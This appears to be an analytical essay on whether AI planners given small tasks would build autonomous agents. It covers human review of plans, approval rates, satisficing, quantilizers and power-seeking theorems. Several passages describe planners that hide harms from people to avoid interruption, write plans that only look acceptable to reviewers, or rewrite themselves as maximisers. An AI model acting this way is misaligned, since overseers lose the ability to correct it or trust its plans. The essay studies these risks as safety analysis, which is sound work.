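Even an identical training signal might not give two AIs the same goal, because systems can learn a goal that merely accompanied success in training. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers that casting them is faster and comes to value casting. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys where keys were always scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. That agent still finished the task, but a similar habit could easily make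 an agent miss a deadline.

Salib then asks in what order three abilities would appear: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and making the improved system share its maker's goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. If so, AI systems of roughly human ability would stop improving themselves until they could pass on their goals, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that such systems might be able to coordinate to avoid an arms race, for example by showing one another their code.

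There are several good replies. Some improvements, such as faster hardware or better information, hardly affect a system's goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks a very large increase in speed could still change priorities. An AI could also forbid its copies from copying themselves and delete them when a job is done. And a system that expects its owners to replace it soon may prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to one that shares none. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything they might want.

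People can also order the improvement. Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, and in the published version he still describes GPT-4 as not very good at machine learning research. OpenAI's agents now do a fair amount of such research because the company tells them to. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted November study in which METR claims that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Salib's forecast of a pause is about what AI systems would choose for themselves, so it has little bearing on improvement that people order.

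Salib's argument is about systems that model their own goals and act to protect them. He excludes tool-like systems that lack such a model, and this is the most important limit for the agent-building claim. A planner that only scores plans may have nothing to protect. It would lower a plan's score for the loss of its own hardware only if that loss made the task more likely to fail, and a plan that ends with the paperclips delivered and the planner deleted could still get the highest score. Ordering paperclips also doesn't require an agent more capable than the planner.

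### Copies and shared goals

Armstrong's plan avoids much of the risk because the agent it creates is a copy of the planner. A copy with the same training has learned the same goals, and for a bounded task it doesn't matter much which of them completes it. If the goal is that 10,000 paperclips reach the office by tomorrow, a delivery arranged by the copy satisfies it completely. Salib's point about rival copies applies to goals such as "maximise the clips that I make", which he thinks training would tend to produce.

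Suppose using a copy raises the chance of staying on the job from 90% to 96%. The agent then succeeds 94.1% of the time, compared with 90% for the direct plan. However, a copy inherits the planner's mistakes along with its goals, so if the planner has misread the request, the agent will misread it in the same way. The benefit also disappears if the handover changes the goal, as it did in Veedrac's story.

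### Danger to the task and danger to people

An agent can do its task perfectly while harming people. Salib describes a cleaning robot that finds no vacuum cleaner in a house and steals one. The floor gets cleaned, so the theft does not lower *s*. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a milder example, in which a machine has one module for each of two kinds of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, and it sells the second module on eBay to reduce the bill. The task succeeds, but the owner no longer has the module for later problems of the second kind.

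An agent can also fail completely without hurting anyone, as usually happens when it crashes after ten minutes. A planner that avoids agents because they are unreliable will therefore lose that reason as they become more reliable, even if they become no safer for other people.

Including the chance of an outside reaction in the calculation counts people only as obstacles. Suppose the robot can clean the floor 98% of the time and always stays on the job. If neighbours notice the theft and stop the work 20% of the time, the robot succeeds 78.4% of the time. If it hides the theft and they stop it only 2% of the time, it succeeds 96% of the time. A planner that counts only success would therefore choose to hide the theft, even though the harm is the same.

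Harm can count against a plan if the score's designer includes it in the cost, *C*. In the first paperclip example, the agent was 3 points ahead of the online purchase when cost was ignored. A 1% chance of damage worth 500 points would lower the agent's score by 5 points and put the purchase ahead. If the score leaves such damage out, the remaining safeguard is *a*, the chance that people approve the plan, which depends on whether they can tell from reading the plan what the agent will do.

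## Whether people reading the plan would refuse to run it

Someone who asks for paperclips and gets back a plan to build an agent can refuse to run it. Holden Karnofsky made this kind of decision the main safeguard of tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked there, replied the same year. Their exchange was about advanced AI in general, but it covers most of what matters for plans that build agents.

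### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In the critique excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky says that programmers can separate calculating from acting in practically all modern software. Since nothing instructs the tool to get its top-scoring action carried out, he sees no reason to expect it to mislead anyone.

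He expected people to relax their checks gradually. If the tool needed more data, it could request it and explain why, and people could drop particular review steps once those steps had proved to work as intended. But he thought anyone who let a powerful AI act freely from the start would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure of it.

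Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that showing someone a plan is much easier than explaining it. If a chess program advises moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring plans to be understandable would mean defining "understandable" precisely enough for a program to optimise it, and Yudkowsky expects that to go wrong in new ways.

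He also points out that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders this way, because human advice is usually too burdensome to get or adds too little. He admits he has made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion.

A plan to order paperclips online is easy to explain, unlike a plan to cure cancer. A plan to build an agent can be easy to understand even when its consequences are not. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the user understands the script within moments and declines to run it because it could try arbitrary strategies that nobody has specified. Being unable to predict what the script would do is reason enough to refuse. However, this user has read arguments about AI safety and already has two websites that sell paperclips.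 Someone with neither advantage might well have run the script.

### Planners that count approval and planners that don't

One commenter on Karnofsky's critique asks whether the tool is supposed to predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it showed them the plan. In the plan score, the first means setting *a* to 1 for every plan, and the second means estimating *a*.

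A planner that sets *a* to 1 may keep ranking a plan to build an agent first, however often people refuse it. Refusing does little harm if the next plan is good, but each new proposal gives somebody another chance to say yes. If people approve such a plan 20% of the time and each decision is independent, at least one of three proposals gets through 49% of the time. Someone who has refused twice will probably refuse again, so the assumption of independence fits better in an office where each request goes to whoever is on duty.

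A planner that estimates *a* has a reason to drop the agent, but Armstrong points out a drawback in *Tools versus agents*. Such a planner won't propose a plan that begins with an obvious crime, because people would stop after the first step and the plan would fail. By the same logic, it favours plans that people never want to stop, including both plans that are acceptable and plans that only look acceptable. The reader's approval doesn't show which kind a plan is. Since a detailed plan may be little more than a list of payments, emails and commands, the reader depends on the planner's summary, and Armstrong thinks that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

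The comments contain two good replies. One is that taking people's reactions into account may make the plans more reasonable, because a plan that people would rightly reject is not effective. The other is that Armstrong assumes a much more powerful and less transparent AI than Karnofsky had in mind, one whose long chains of inference nobody can follow. Both replies seem right when the task is to get paperclips, because a plan that looks like an order from a known supplier usually is one. They are less convincing when the task is to cure cancer, because a plan can look excellent to every available expert and still be bad.

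Veedrac's story covers the easier case, in which the script wasn't selected for how likely the user was to run it. Veedrac remarks that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent had been optimising to get the user to run it.

### How many agent-building plans reviewers must recognise

Suppose reviewers approve ordinary plans 95% of the time. They approve agent-building plans 20% of the time if they recognise them as such, and 95% of the time if they don't. The share of agent-building plans they recognise is *r*. Once the agent is running, it works 99% of the time. This example leaves out costs.

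The agent-building plan is approved and works with probability 0.99 × (0.95 − 0.75*r*). If the best direct plan works with probability *d*, it is approved and works with probability 0.95*d*. The direct plan scores higher when

**r > 1.27 × (1 − d / 0.99).**

| Direct plan works | Share of agent-building plans that reviewers must recognise |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | about 5% |
| 90% | about 12% |
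| 60% | about 50% |
| 30% | about 88% |
| 20% | more than 100%, so recognition is never enough |

When a good direct plan exists, even very inattentive reviewers are enough to make it score higher than building an agent. If the best direct plan works less than about 21% of the time, the agent scores higher even when reviewers recognise every agent-building plan, because they still approve a few, and those few add more to the score than a direct plan that usually fails.

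All of this assumes that the planner considers whether people will approve its plan. If it doesn't, weak screening rarely prevents the agent from running. Suppose the direct plan works 90% of the time and reviewers recognise 12% of agent-building plans. A planner that considers approval proposes the direct plan, so no agent runs, but one that ignores approval always proposes the agent, and people run it 86% of the time.

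Armstrong's point about selection also makes the average recognition rate misleading. Suppose reviewers recognise half of all agent-building plans, but recognise one of them only 5% of the time. That plan has about a 90% chance of being both approved and successful, compared with 85.5% for the direct plan, so a planner that accounts for the chance of refusal would choose it. The planner's choice depends on the recognition rate for the best-scoring agent-building plan, which may be much lower than the average. A planner that searches through millions of plans is more likely to find such an exception than one that has only a few to choose from.

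### What checking the code can establish

Critics sometimes make a stronger claim, that sensible people would refuse to run any unverified autonomous code. How much this claim supports their objection depends on what verification can do.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published what is now called Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

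For example, no checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever place an order for more than $1,000. Suppose such a checker existed, and a program that places no orders searches for a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one. If we added a final line that orders $2,000 worth of paperclips, the new program would place the order only if the search ended, so we could use the checker to find out whether the search ends. The same trick would work on every other program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for all programs whether they will ever stop.

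Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about some particular programs, or to build a cautious checker that rejects everything it can't settle. If a program must stop after a fixed number of steps and can receive only a limited range of inputs, a checker could in principle try every case, though this might take far too long. A deadline and a budget therefore make an agent somewhat easier to check, as well as limiting what it can do.

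Formal proof, the strongest form of checking in use, is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets a written specification. Researchers have produced such proofs for some compilers and small operating-system kernels. A proof doesn't cover anything outside the specification, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware and about whatever the program communicates with. It is fairly easy to write a specification for "spend at most $150 and stop by noon tomorrow", but nobody knows how to write one for "do nothing the office manager would object to".

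Veedrac's script is also hard to check because the model writes most of the code that matters after the user has read the script. A proof about the script can cover that code only by relying on limits that hold whatever the model writes. For example, the card might have $150 on it, the network connection might reach only two suppliers, and a timer might end every process at noon. These limits are much easier to check than the agent, but they still allow it to waste the $150 on the wrong size of paperclip.

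Nobody could refuse to run all unverified code, because almost all the software in an ordinary office, including the browser someone would use to buy the paperclips, has no formal proof of correctness. A more realistic rule would be to refuse only unverified code that makes its own decisions. Readers who followed this rule couldn't be swayed by a persuasive summary, but they would also reject agents worth running.

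The alternative to a flat refusal is to judge each case. In the original paperclip example, the agent's 3-point lead makes it worth running only if the chance of an accident that loses 500 points is below 0.6%. If the direct plan worked only 1% of the time, the agent would add 97 points, and an accident risk of up to about 19% would be acceptable. Someone reading a loop around a language model might be able to tell a 2% risk from a 40% one, but surely can't tell 0.5% from 2%. So for paperclips, careful judgement leads to nearly the same result as a flat refusal, but the two can lead to opposite decisions when a task has no good direct plan.

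### How carefully people read

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to plans to build an agent, but a good deal on how they review code written by AI. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to read before the change is added to the main version of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 and the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

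| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have given very little of it to the extra requests.

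The obvious signs of bad code didn't increase. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The team also compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. AI-written requests were as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from that review to merging. Review probably became thinner mainly because of the volume of work, rather than because reviewers especially trusted AI.

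Studies of open-source software differ on how closely people review AI-generated code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These findings are compatible if people either skip reviewing AI-generated code or go through more rounds when they do review it.

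*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for requests with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. However, their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written requests, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

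Reviewers can get help from AI. Nearly all the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had some experience with this, and 79% used AI to understand a request or guide their review. But the survey did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. The interviews suggest that developers turn to it because they already have too much to review.

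A person deciding how to get paperclips has only one plan to read, so volume matters less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the closest evidence. Users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. The plan step closely resembles Karnofsky's tool, since the model works out an approach, shows it and waits. People may reject plans because they want a different design, not because they see a danger, but they clearly don't approve them automatically.

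The figures for single actions are much worse. Anthropic had an outside firm give a coding job to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with its classifier. Neither fact easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%, which fits the common experience of clicking "yes" out of habit after many requests.

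As a rough test, suppose people approve 97% of ordinary plans but only 86.4% of agent-building plans, the rate at which the testers approved dangerous commands. If the agent works 99% of the time, the direct plan scores higher when it works more than 88% of the time. If people instead refuse agent-building plans at the rate of those who had seen 50 or more requests, the direct plan has to work more than about 97% of the time. Ordering paperclips might be reliable enough to score higher in the first case but not in the second.

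### When people ask for the agent

In the calculation, people approve only 20% of the agent-building plans they recognise. That assumption may have been fair in 2012, when Karnofsky could appeal to conventional wisdom about letting computers act, but it is a strange one for people who have chosen to install a coding agent. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

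Many users also ask for additional agents. In March, Willison (2026) noted that coding agents from many companies could now start subagents, separate sessions of a model that each work on part of a job. He quotes an example in which the user calls on three subagents by name, one to reproduce a fault, one to trace the code responsible and one to fix it. In such cases, the user wrote the agent-building plan and the AI only has to carry it out.

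Products differ in whether the AI may start a subagent on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, says that Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a June version that added a choice of settings. One forbids subagents, another keeps the old rule, and a "proactive" setting lets Codex start one whenever it judges this useful. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code needs no permission to start a subagent, even in the mode where it asks the user about most shell commands, which suggests that its designers consider creating another agent less risky than deleting a file.

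That is less reckless than it sounds, because a subagent that looks for a bug and reports back is closer to one of Drexler's services than to the agent in Armstrong's argument. But it also means that the word "agent" in a plan no longer gives most users a reason to refuse. They are more likely to object to what the agent can access, such as a bank account or a live website.

Screening becomes much weaker if people approve 80% of the agent-building plans they recognise instead of 20%. For a direct plan that works 90% of the time to score higher, reviewers then have to recognise about 58% of agent-building plans rather than 12%. Even if they recognise every agent-building plan, the direct plan scores higher only if it works more than about 83% of the time.

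People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. An interruption can prevent a serious mistake that nobody foresaw from the plan. But somebody has to be watching, which takes up user time that a direct plan for a small task wouldn't.

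If people come to approve plans to build agents as readily as other plans, *a* no longer favours the direct plan, and the choice depends only on reliability and cost.

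## Planners that settle for good enough

Someone who needs paperclips by tomorrow usually orders from the first shop they think of that will probably do, without comparing every way of getting them. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, called this "satisficing" in the 1950s. He argued that people and animals seldom find the best option and instead settle for one that meets their needs. If planners choose this way, it may not matter that an agent-building plan scores slightly higher than a direct plan, because the planner isn't looking for the highest score.

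Writers on AI use Simon's word "satisficing" for at least three different things. One is a *pass-or-fail goal*, which gives the planner full credit for reaching it and no extra credit for exceeding it. Another is a *score threshold*, which makes every plan above a certain score acceptable. The third is *early stopping*, which ends the search as soon as the planner finds an acceptable plan. A planner can have any of these without the others, and they differ greatly in how well they prevent it from choosing a plan that involves building an agent.

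### One pink car

In Arbital's entry on mild optimization, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose only goal is that at least one car is pink. It scores 1 if there is a pink car and 0 if there isn't, so a second pink car adds nothing to its score. One might expect it to paint one car and stop.

But the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 99.99% chance of producing a pink car scores higher than one with a 99.9% chance, and painting more cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one is pink. If nothing else counts, the highest-scoring plan may therefore be to turn everything within reach into pink cars.

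A pass-or-fail goal has the same effect on a planner as leaving cost out of the score. It also means that an agent doesn't have to beat the direct plan to be included, because the planner can use both. Suppose ordering paperclips works 99.9% of the time, and an agent that watches the order would rescue half of the failures. If the agent ruins 0.02% of good orders, for example by cancelling them, the combined plan fails about 0.07% of the time instead of 0.1%, so the planner would add the agent. If the agent ruined 0.06% of good orders, the combined plan would fail about 0.11% of the time, and the planner would leave the agent out.

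A limited goal does not produce limited effort, because an agent that wants only one box of paperclips still has a reason to keep making it more certain that it gets that box.

### Accepting anything above a threshold

A planner with a score threshold can accept any plan that scores high enough, rather than having to find the best one. If the AI may use any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, it can buy a tin of paint and ignore the remaining 5%. However, Arbital points out that the rule doesn't exclude extreme plans, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, whatever it involves.

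What goes into the score determines whether a threshold excludes the agent. In the paperclip example from the first section, the direct plan scored 95 and the agent 98 when only success counted. With cost and approval included, the direct plan scored about 92 and the agent about 49.

| Threshold | Only success counts | Cost and approval also count |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both plans pass | Both plans pass |
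| 90 | Both plans pass | Only the direct plan passes |
| 97 | Only the agent passes | Neither plan passes |

A threshold can exclude the agent only if the agent scores lower than the direct plan, and in that case a maximiser would avoid it too. If the agent scores higher, raising the threshold eventually leaves the agent as the only choice.

Stuart Armstrong made a stronger claim in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He compared a maximiser and a satisficer that pursue the same goal. Since the satisficer sometimes takes an option with a lower expected value:

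**expected value with the maximiser ≥ expected value with the satisficer.**

Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would meet its target. Armstrong argued that it could also meet the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the strategy to the maximiser. For a system that can modify itself, the rewrite may be easier. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-written rules prevent this kind of self-modification.

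The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's. A satisficer gives a plan no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, so it has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser if its present method also passes. One reader asked why it wouldn't be content to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not.

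Another reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her target.

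Sally's trouble comes from applying her threshold again at each step. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance can include the instruction "turn down the first prize", so it doesn't need to become a maximiser. Another participant made much the same point about choosing a strategy instead of individual moves, and Armstrong took it to show that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. That is true in the game show, but with a target of 8.5 this planner would be equally content to take the 9 paperclips. It behaves like a maximiser only when its target is as high as the best available plan can reach.

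Armstrong also notes that his inequality may not hold if other agents penalise the maximiser for being one. The people in the previous section who refuse to run agents impose such a penalty. If they recognise the agent, a plan to build a maximiser can fall below the threshold while a plan to make an ordinary purchase meets it.

A plan that will almost certainly make no paperclips can still pass a threshold on the expected number. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million paperclips has an expected value of 10, which passes a threshold of 9. A commenter suggested capping the number of paperclips before calculating the expected value, so that anything above 9 counts as 9. The gamble then has an expected value of 0.000009 and fails. But Armstrong pointed out that maximising a capped quantity is still maximising, which brings back the problem with the pink car.

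By 2015, Armstrong had written a post called *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, whose title describes the weakness better than the earlier one. A threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the planner will choose.

### A cheeseburger with 90% probability

An example from an online forum shows how a limited request can lead an AI to create an agent that maximises. Lawrence asks an AI to get him a cheeseburger with a probability of at least 90%. The local burger place is closed, so the AI's usual plan won't work. The next simplest plan is to give the problem to a few more computers. The AI tells them to maximise the probability of a cheeseburger, because that is slightly simpler to specify than a probability capped at 90%, and Lawrence's request doesn't require a cap.

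This is the same change that Veedrac's script made when it turned "lots" of paperclips into "the most". The example adds a reason why the change might happen, which is that a maximising instruction is shorter. It would be easy to require the AI to pass the 90% limit on to any agent it builds, and Arbital suggests that building an AI which optimises no harder than its maker could still count as a mild solution. The rule is difficult to enforce, though, because maximising can enter a plan in many places besides an explicit order to an agent. At almost any step, the AI can take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

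Another participant in the discussion proposed a spending limit. Lawrence could offer up to $10 for a burger, and the AI would either find a plan within that budget or report that it couldn't. The AI would have to price everything a plan uses as Lawrence would. The participant pointed out that the cost is unclear if, for example, the AI gets a free burger by tweeting at the company until it sends a coupon. The limit would still rule out a plan that runs expensive computers for a week, but not a fifty-cent script like Veedrac's.

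### When the search stops early

Early stopping is closest to what Simon had in mind, and it gives the best protection in easy cases. The planner considers one plan at a time and returns the first acceptable one, so it returns an agent-building plan only if it reaches that plan before any acceptable direct plan.

Suppose 20% of the plans that a search generates are direct plans for the task, 1% build an agent, and the rest are useless. With an easy threshold, half of the direct plans and 90% of the agent-building plans pass. Then 10% of all generated plans are acceptable direct plans and 0.9% are acceptable agent-building plans. The first acceptable plan therefore builds an agent in about 8% of searches (0.9 / 10.9).

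Now suppose the user demands much better results, so that only 1% of the direct plans pass, while 80% of the agent-building plans still do. The figures become 0.2% and 0.8%, so four searches in five end with an agent, even though the planner generates the same plans in the same proportions. A user who keeps rejecting answers and asking for a better method raises the standard in this way.

A planner can also consider plans in a fixed order instead of a random one. If it starts with what people usually do, it would first consider buying paperclips from a shop. If it starts with the shortest plans, it might quickly reach "build an agent that gets paperclips". For a language model, training largely determines which plans come first.

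The forum discussion about the cheeseburger includes a useful distinction between giving a planner more computing power and giving it more options. If a planner tries plans from least to most extreme and stops at the first that works, more computing power does no harm, because the search still ends at the same plan. More options can do harm, because the old ordering may put a new option in the wrong place. For example, clicking a link that starts a program to buy and sell things all night belongs near the end of the list, even though the click looks like a tiny action. A planner that has just gained the ability to run code therefore needs its ordering checked again, even if it always chose sensibly before.

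### Turner's counting argument

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a mathematical argument that satisficing does little to change the general direction of a planner's choices. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they extended earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on maximisers, showing that many other ways of choosing, including satisficing, also tend toward the larger of two sets of outcomes. They describe this as a tendency to seek power because staying active and keeping options open usually leaves more outcomes within reach.

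Their small example comes from Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A maximiser picks a fruit in four of them and death in two.

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. When death is worth 0, which happens in two of the six orders, it always picks a fruit. In the other four, it is equally likely to pick death or a fruit, so death is never the more likely choice.

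The general result needs several assumptions:

1. The planner chooses from a finite set of options, and its choice depends only on their expected values.
2. The larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one. This means that swapping the labels of outcomes can turn the smaller set into *n* separate parts of the larger set, without changing the options available overall.
3. "Most" refers to reshuffled values. Starting from any assignment of values to outcomes, one counts all the ways of rearranging those values.

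Under these assumptions, at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2, because there are two fruits and one way to die.

The result covers so many decision rules because it assumes very little about any of them. Averaged over the six orders, the maximiser and the satisficer each die a third of the time, as would a player who ignored the values and chose at random. When every rearrangement counts equally, no outcome has an advantage over another, so the two fruits together get two-thirds of the choices. The theorem therefore shows that satisficing does not remove the tendency, but not that satisficers are particularly attracted to power.

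The result does not apply to a planner that checks options in a fixed order and stops at the first acceptable one, because its choice depends on that order as well as on the options' values. Suppose the player in the example considers death first and accepts anything worth at least 3. Death is worth 10 or 5 in four of the six ways of assigning the values, so the player dies in those four and gets a fruit in only two, which reverses the tendency. Similarly, a planner that always checks the shops first could keep choosing direct plans even if acceptable agent-building plans greatly outnumbered them.

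The requirement for copies also limits what the theorem implies about agents. Suppose a direct plan leads to one outcome for certain, while each agent-building plan is a gamble between several outcomes. Relabelling outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble, so none of the agent-building plans is a copy of the direct plan, however many there are.

Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. But they expect better learning algorithms to show this tendency more strongly, because a better algorithm can reach more outcomes when its designers change the reward. Their example is an older algorithm that never got out of the first room in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever the reward, and so couldn't show any tendency to leave.

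### What the counting leaves out

David Thorstad's main objection, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is that real goals are not random rearrangements. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would count against helping. But that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to hurt her, however many harmful acts are available.

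The same objection applies to a planner with a limited task. The office manager has asked for paperclips, and the planner scores plans by whether paperclips arrive. Other goals, made by reassigning the same values to different outcomes, would favour keeping an agent running next week, but they don't affect this planner's scores.

The theorem is more relevant when nobody knows what values a system has learned. If training could easily have produced any rearrangement of those values, it is fair to worry about what most rearrangements favour. But Thorstad replies that this has to be shown, because designers choose rewards and training environments with some care rather than assigning values at random.

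Thorstad also offers a thought experiment called Dreamland. In the simplest versions of the theorem, being shut down is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few rearrangements favour it. He replaces that state with a large network of harmless ones, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going to Dreamland.

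One response is to accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make most agents harmless. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down. Thorstad has some sympathy for that response, but it means that we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. The second response seems clearly right, and it also applies to plans. A thousand scripts that differ only in their variable names shouldn't count as a thousand reasons to expect a script.

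According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that if we assume very little about an AI's designers, the AI would tend only to keep its options open, keep its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might not even keep the AI's options open, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. The tendency to leave less to chance is the most relevant here. It could favour an agent that corrects for surprises along the way, or count against an agent whose own behaviour is hard to predict. Which effect matters more depends on how reliable the particular agent is.

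### Drawing from a trusted source

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of modest planner in 2015. Her *quantilizer* neither looks for the best plan nor accepts everything above a fixed score. It begins with a *base distribution*, a trusted source of plans that gives the probability of each plan before any selection for quality. This might be the range of plans that competent office workers would write. The quantilizer then works as follows:

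1. It ranks the plans by score, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, splitting the last plan if necessary.
3. It picks one of these plans at random, with the base probabilities scaled up by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1.

Suppose four kinds of plan for getting paperclips have the following base probabilities. The first three columns are the inputs, and the remaining columns give the chance that the quantilizer picks each plan.

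| Plan | Score | Base probability | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an agent | 98 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Order from two suppliers | 96 | 15% | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| Order from the usual supplier | 95 | 60% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Walk to a shop | 90 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A maximiser would always build the agent. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer usually orders from two suppliers, which is almost as good. With *q* = 0.01, it always builds the agent too.

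The method comes with a guarantee. The quantilizer can multiply the probability of any plan by at most 1/*q*, so the same limit applies to any set of plans *S*:

**chance of picking a plan in S ≤ (base probability of S) / q.**

If agent-building plans have a base probability of one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if every agent-building plan scores higher than every direct plan. Unlike the human screening in the previous section, it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an agent-building plan.

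The limit also applies to harm. If plans from the trusted source cause an average of $1 of unforeseen damage, plans from the quantilizer cause an average of at most $1/*q*, or $100 when *q* is 0.01. This holds even if nobody specifies in advance what the damage might be.

A common alternative to a quantilizer is to draw several plans from the same base distribution and keep the best. With *k* draws, this can make a rare plan almost *k* times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 returns a plan that ranks, on average, above 99.5% of the base distribution, and it can make a rare, top-scoring plan 100 times as likely. Keeping the best of 199 draws gives the same average rank but can make such a plan about 199 times as likely, so the exposure is about twice as high.

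### When agents become ordinary

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on its base distribution. Arbital considers it a key advantage that a quantilizer is less likely to build a more powerful optimiser, whereas a satisficer may do so as readily as it chooses any other plan that is good enough. This is true if building an optimiser is rare in the base distribution. If that distribution is based on what people do, the limit on how likely the quantilizer is to build one weakens as more people write agents.

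| Base probability of building an agent | Limit with *q* = 0.5 | Limit with *q* = 0.1 | Limit with *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
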